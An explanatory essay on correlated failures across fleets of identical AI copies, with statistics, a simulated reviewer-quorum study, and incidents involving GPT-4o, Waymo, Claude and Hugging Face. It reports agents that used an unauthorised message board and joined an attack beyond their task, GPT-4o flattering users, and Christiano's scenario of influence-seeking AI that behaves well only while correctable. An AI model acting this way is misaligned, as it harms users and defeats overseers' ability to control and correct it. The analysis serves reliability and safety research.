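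A fleet whose copies all fail together can also build up a misleadingly good record. It has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a failure, which would give its operator 3.65 million failure-free days of operation by single copies. Because the copies fail together, those days amount to only 365 independent observations, so the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the daily failure rate at about 1 in 120. Treating each copy's days as independent would wrongly put the bound below 1 in a million.

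For cases between the extremes, the correlation ρ between any two copies gives the variance of the daily count:

variance = N × p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

This is the earlier formula for the average of N votes, multiplied by N². With 10,000 copies and a ρ of only 0.01, the variance is 101 times that of independent copies, and the standard deviation rises from about 3 failures to about 32.

Dividing N by 1 + (N − 1)ρ gives the number of independent copies whose average would vary as much as the average of the N copies. By this measure, a thousand copies with a ρ of 0.01 are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. As with votes, though, two fleets with the same ρ can have very different worst days.

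### When copies with the same weights fail together

Shared weights alone do not make failures cluster. If each copy handles its own requests, drawn separately from the operational profile, the copies fail independently even if the model always fails on certain inputs. On any given day, only a few copies receive those inputs.

Failures bunch when something changes the inputs or the working conditions of many copies at once. Let p(d) be a copy's chance of failing on day d. Then

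variance of the daily count = average of N × p(d)(1 − p(d)) + N² × variance of p(d).

The first term is about 10 for the fleet of 10,000. The second grows with the square of the fleet's size, so large fleets are sensitive to small changes in conditions. If p(d) typically differs from its average by about a third, the variance for 10,000 copies is twice what it would be with a constant p(d). For a million copies, a difference of about 3% has the same effect.

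An operator who wants to know how bad the worst day could be has to look for coupling factors, including the weights that the copies share.

| Other coupling factor | How one cause reaches many copies |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions | A business puts the same text ahead of every request, including any mistake in it |
| Retrieved documents and tools | Many copies read the same database or call the same service |
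| Updates | The developer replaces the weights everywhere within a day or two |
| Serving software | The same programs route requests and pick tokens for many copies |
| A circulating input | People pass around a question, or a trick for getting past a model's refusals |
| Messages between copies | One copy's output becomes another's input |
| Human support | Copies in difficulty call on the same few staff |

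Several of these common causes would also affect a fleet of different models. An out-of-date price list misleads any model that relies on it. A circulating trick depends more on the weights, because every copy has the same probability of failure, θ(x), on a given input x. If the trick works half the time on one copy, it works half the time on each of the others, and an attacker can choose when to use it.

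Shared support staff are an easily overlooked coupling factor. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic signals across the city, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation from remote staff first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and the delays added to the congestion.

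Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the taxis "froze and caused traffic jams". Some blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam could mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the support system treats each car as independent.

Requests for help can quickly outgrow the staff. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, two people can handle the work if each car asks for help once every ten hours and each request takes a minute. If each car asks six times an hour, the company needs a hundred people.

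### Many reviewers, one faulty source

Retrieved documents matter most when copies vote on a decision. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (September 2026), He and Yu simulated groups of three AI reviewers that vote on changes to computer systems. In each faulty run, an error corrupted evidence about an unsafe change. The table shows how often the group approved the change.

| Reviewers and evidence | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
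| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

He and Yu ran no language models. They programmed the faults and set the chance that a reviewer would be misled by them, and the "three models" differed only in their labels. The simulation therefore shows what follows if different models are equally likely to be misled, but only a test of real models could establish whether they are. It also left out flaws that all copies of a model share, so the 6.7% for one model with separate evidence is optimistic. In the tests on mistral-small-24b, copies usually failed on the same missions, which suggests that such flaws can be large.

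Voting makes the mistake more common here, as it did with the medical myth. If each reviewer who reads the corrupted evidence approves the change 94% of the time, a majority vote of three reviewers approves it 99.0% of the time, and a majority vote of seven approves it 99.96% of the time.

He and Yu also count how many separate faults it would take to affect enough reviewers to pass a change. If three of five reviewers must approve and three of the five read the same out-of-date data feed, one fault is enough. They prove that adding reviewers never raises this number if the required number of approvals stays the same, because any group that could pass the change before can still pass it.

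Separate evidence also raised the rate of disagreement among simulated reviewers from 26% to 91%, which made trouble easier to notice because an operator could treat disagreement as a warning.

He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models in the same way. In one, the proposed action is to delete a copy of a database. The monitoring system wrongly reports that the copy is unused, but two other sources correctly show that it is busy.

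### Fleets that behaved alike

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

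OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company believes the changes made the model sycophantic only in combination, so testing each one separately would not have revealed the problem.

The company did test the combined model. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company released it anyway. Trying an update on a few copies first protects the rest only if someone measures what goes wrong.

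In a more physical example, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its cars in July 2026 because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 100% of those cars as having the defect.

The events were clustered. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Every recalled car had the flaw, but it showed only in cars that encountered certain kinds of roadworks. The filing does not distinguish faults in trained weights from faults in the driving system's ordinary code.

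### Faults that reached only some copies

Between August and early September 2025, Claude models gave some users noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the software and settings used to run the models, which affected users unevenly.

The first sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic later raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so the bad answers were concentrated among particular users. About 30% of users of the coding tool Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to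 the wrong kind of server.

The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in a compiler (the software that translates a program for a chip), could remove the most likely token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on details such as how many requests a chip was processing together, so the same question could trigger the fault one time and not the next.

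Partial failures like these, which the alpha-factor model allows for in pumps, can be harder to find than complete ones. Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not start investigating until late that month, partly because the symptoms differed between platforms and looked like random variation. OpenAI saw within a weekend that its update had gone wrong. Sycophancy may have been easier to notice, but a fault that affects everyone is also less likely to produce contradictory reports.

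### Shared weights or shared messages

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

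The evidence suggests that so many agents acted alike mainly because they shared messages, rather than because they shared weights. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes models communicating through unauthorised channels. Identical weights were not necessary, because more than one model took part. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title as the investigators' report, attributes most of the activity to one internal model and roughly 5% to another, GPT-5.6 Sol.

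The shared weights probably still contributed. Agents joined partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers", as Wijk and colleagues put it, and copies of one model would share that inclination. The agents that found the board had also usually been given an impossible task by mistake, so they had a common reason to look for a way round it. The investigators analysed only agents that used the board, so there was no comparison group of copies with the same weights but no messages.

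For a safety case, the incident is closer to a cascade than to a common-cause failure, because one agent's output drew in the next agent. A calculation that assumed the agents were isolated and gave each its own failure rate would have missed it.

### One repair for every copy

Uniformity also makes a fleet easier to repair. Late on the Sunday after the update, OpenAI changed the instructions that every GPT-4o conversation received. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the full reversal took about 24 hours. Waymo owned all the cars in its construction-zone recall, so it had no other owners to notify. It began installing the recall software on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driving without a human had it.

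A mistake by one copy is also evidence about every other copy, unlike a worn bearing in one pump. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, and slowed down instead of stopping. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles.

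Rare flaws also show up sooner in a large fleet of identical copies. Suppose a flaw causes a failure once in a million demands and each copy handles 100 demands a day. With one copy, the first failure would take about 27 years, on average, to appear. With 10,000 copies, the flaw would cause a failure about once a day, and one repair would remove it from all of them. If the company instead ran 10,000 different models, each with its own flaw of this kind, it would eventually face 10,000 first failures and need 10,000 repairs.

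This advantage depends on one copy failing before the others, as happened in the flooded road case. If a trigger reaches every copy at the same moment, there is no time for a repair.

An inadequate repair also reaches every copy. After the Phoenix events, Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it had improved how they responded to closures, but the seven cars later drove into construction lanes in the Bay Area.

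Updates that deliver repairs can also introduce new faults, as the GPT-4o update did. Developers limit this danger by giving an update to a small group first. Suppose 100 copies try the update for one day. If it makes each copy fail independently with a probability of 1 in 50 that day, the trial has an 87% chance of producing at least one failure. If it instead makes all copies fail together on one day in 1,000, the trial will miss the flaw 99.9% of the time. A longer trial would help a little but delay urgent repairs.

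### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In the incidents so far, people could withdraw the faulty system and carry on. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a case in which they could not. In this scenario, society has handed much of its work to AI systems. Some of these systems developed a tendency to seek influence during training, and they behave well because that is the best way to keep that influence.

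In Christiano's scenario, a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack pushes a few AI systems into conditions unlike those they were trained for. They fail, which makes the disturbance worse and pushes more systems outside familiar conditions. Christiano thinks society could eventually become too dependent on AI systems to recover from a "correlated automation failure". The influence-seeking systems would then have no more reason to behave well, since nobody could correct them.

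A cascade can pass between quite different systems, so the argument does not require copies of one model. Copies would, however, make the problem worse in one respect. If a model behaves well only while people can correct it, the same is true of every copy, and years of good behaviour by the whole fleet would be little evidence of how the copies would behave once people could no longer correct them.

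One objection is that no shock affects every copy equally. The San Francisco blackout stopped some taxis, but the fleet still got through thousands of dark traffic signals. Operators can also limit a failure by taking manual control or returning to an older version of the software, and in the cases above they acted within hours or days.

But those recoveries relied on things that still worked. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it still had the file and its staff did not need the new version to do the work. A society in Christiano's scenario would be trying to repair its systems with the help of systems that were failing. So how much that objection reassures us depends on whether people keep a way to restore service without relying on the fleet.

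A second objection is that the tendency to seek influence is a conjecture. The GPT-4o, Waymo and Claude faults are not evidence for it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to pass a test. If the conjecture is wrong, Christiano's account loses the part in which systems stop cooperating on purpose, but the chain of failures remains possible because ordinary flaws and a shared trigger would be enough to start one.

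### The monoculture argument

A farmer who plants a single variety of wheat can lose the whole crop to one disease. The algorithmic monoculture argument is that decisions carry a similar risk. If many organisations rely on one algorithm, its mistakes affect the same people or recur in the same situations everywhere.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants (invented figures). A good applicant who applies to all ten gets one wrong rejection on average. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a good applicant is 1 in 10 billion. If they all use the same algorithm in the same way, all ten reject the same 10% of good applicants. As with the fleet of 10,000 copies, the average number of errors is the same in both cases, and only their distribution differs.

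*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. When two firms hire from the same ranking, the second gets the next candidate on the list, even if the ranking is wrong. With a separate assessment, it would have evaluated the remaining candidates afresh. This loss can occur without a shock, such as a disease in a crop monoculture.

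*Scaling Sameness*, from Australia's Gradient Institute, extends the argument to groups of AI agents that check each other. Agents that make the same error appear to agree, so the institute advises organisations to treat unanimous answers to unclear or unfamiliar questions as a possible warning, and to also use human review and rule-based checks.

One argument for a shared model is that it may be more reliable. If a mix of ten models fails three times as often as the best one, the fleet of 10,000 copies has 30 failures a day instead of ten. Spreading failures out is worth the extra failures only where a day with many failures does much more than ten times the damage of a day with a tenth as many.

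Using different models may also protect against shared errors less than expected. Gradient Institute reports that in Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer roughly 60% of the time. On a four-option multiple-choice question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors overlap most among the more accurate models, which organisations are also most likely to choose for important work.

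A company could run half of its copies on each of two models. Suppose each model has a flaw that makes all its copies fail on 1 day in 1,000. If the two flaws have different triggers, 5,000 copies fail on about 2 days in 1,000. The average is still ten failures a day, but the worst day has half as many. If the same event triggers both flaws, all 10,000 copies fail at once, and the company has paid to test two models.
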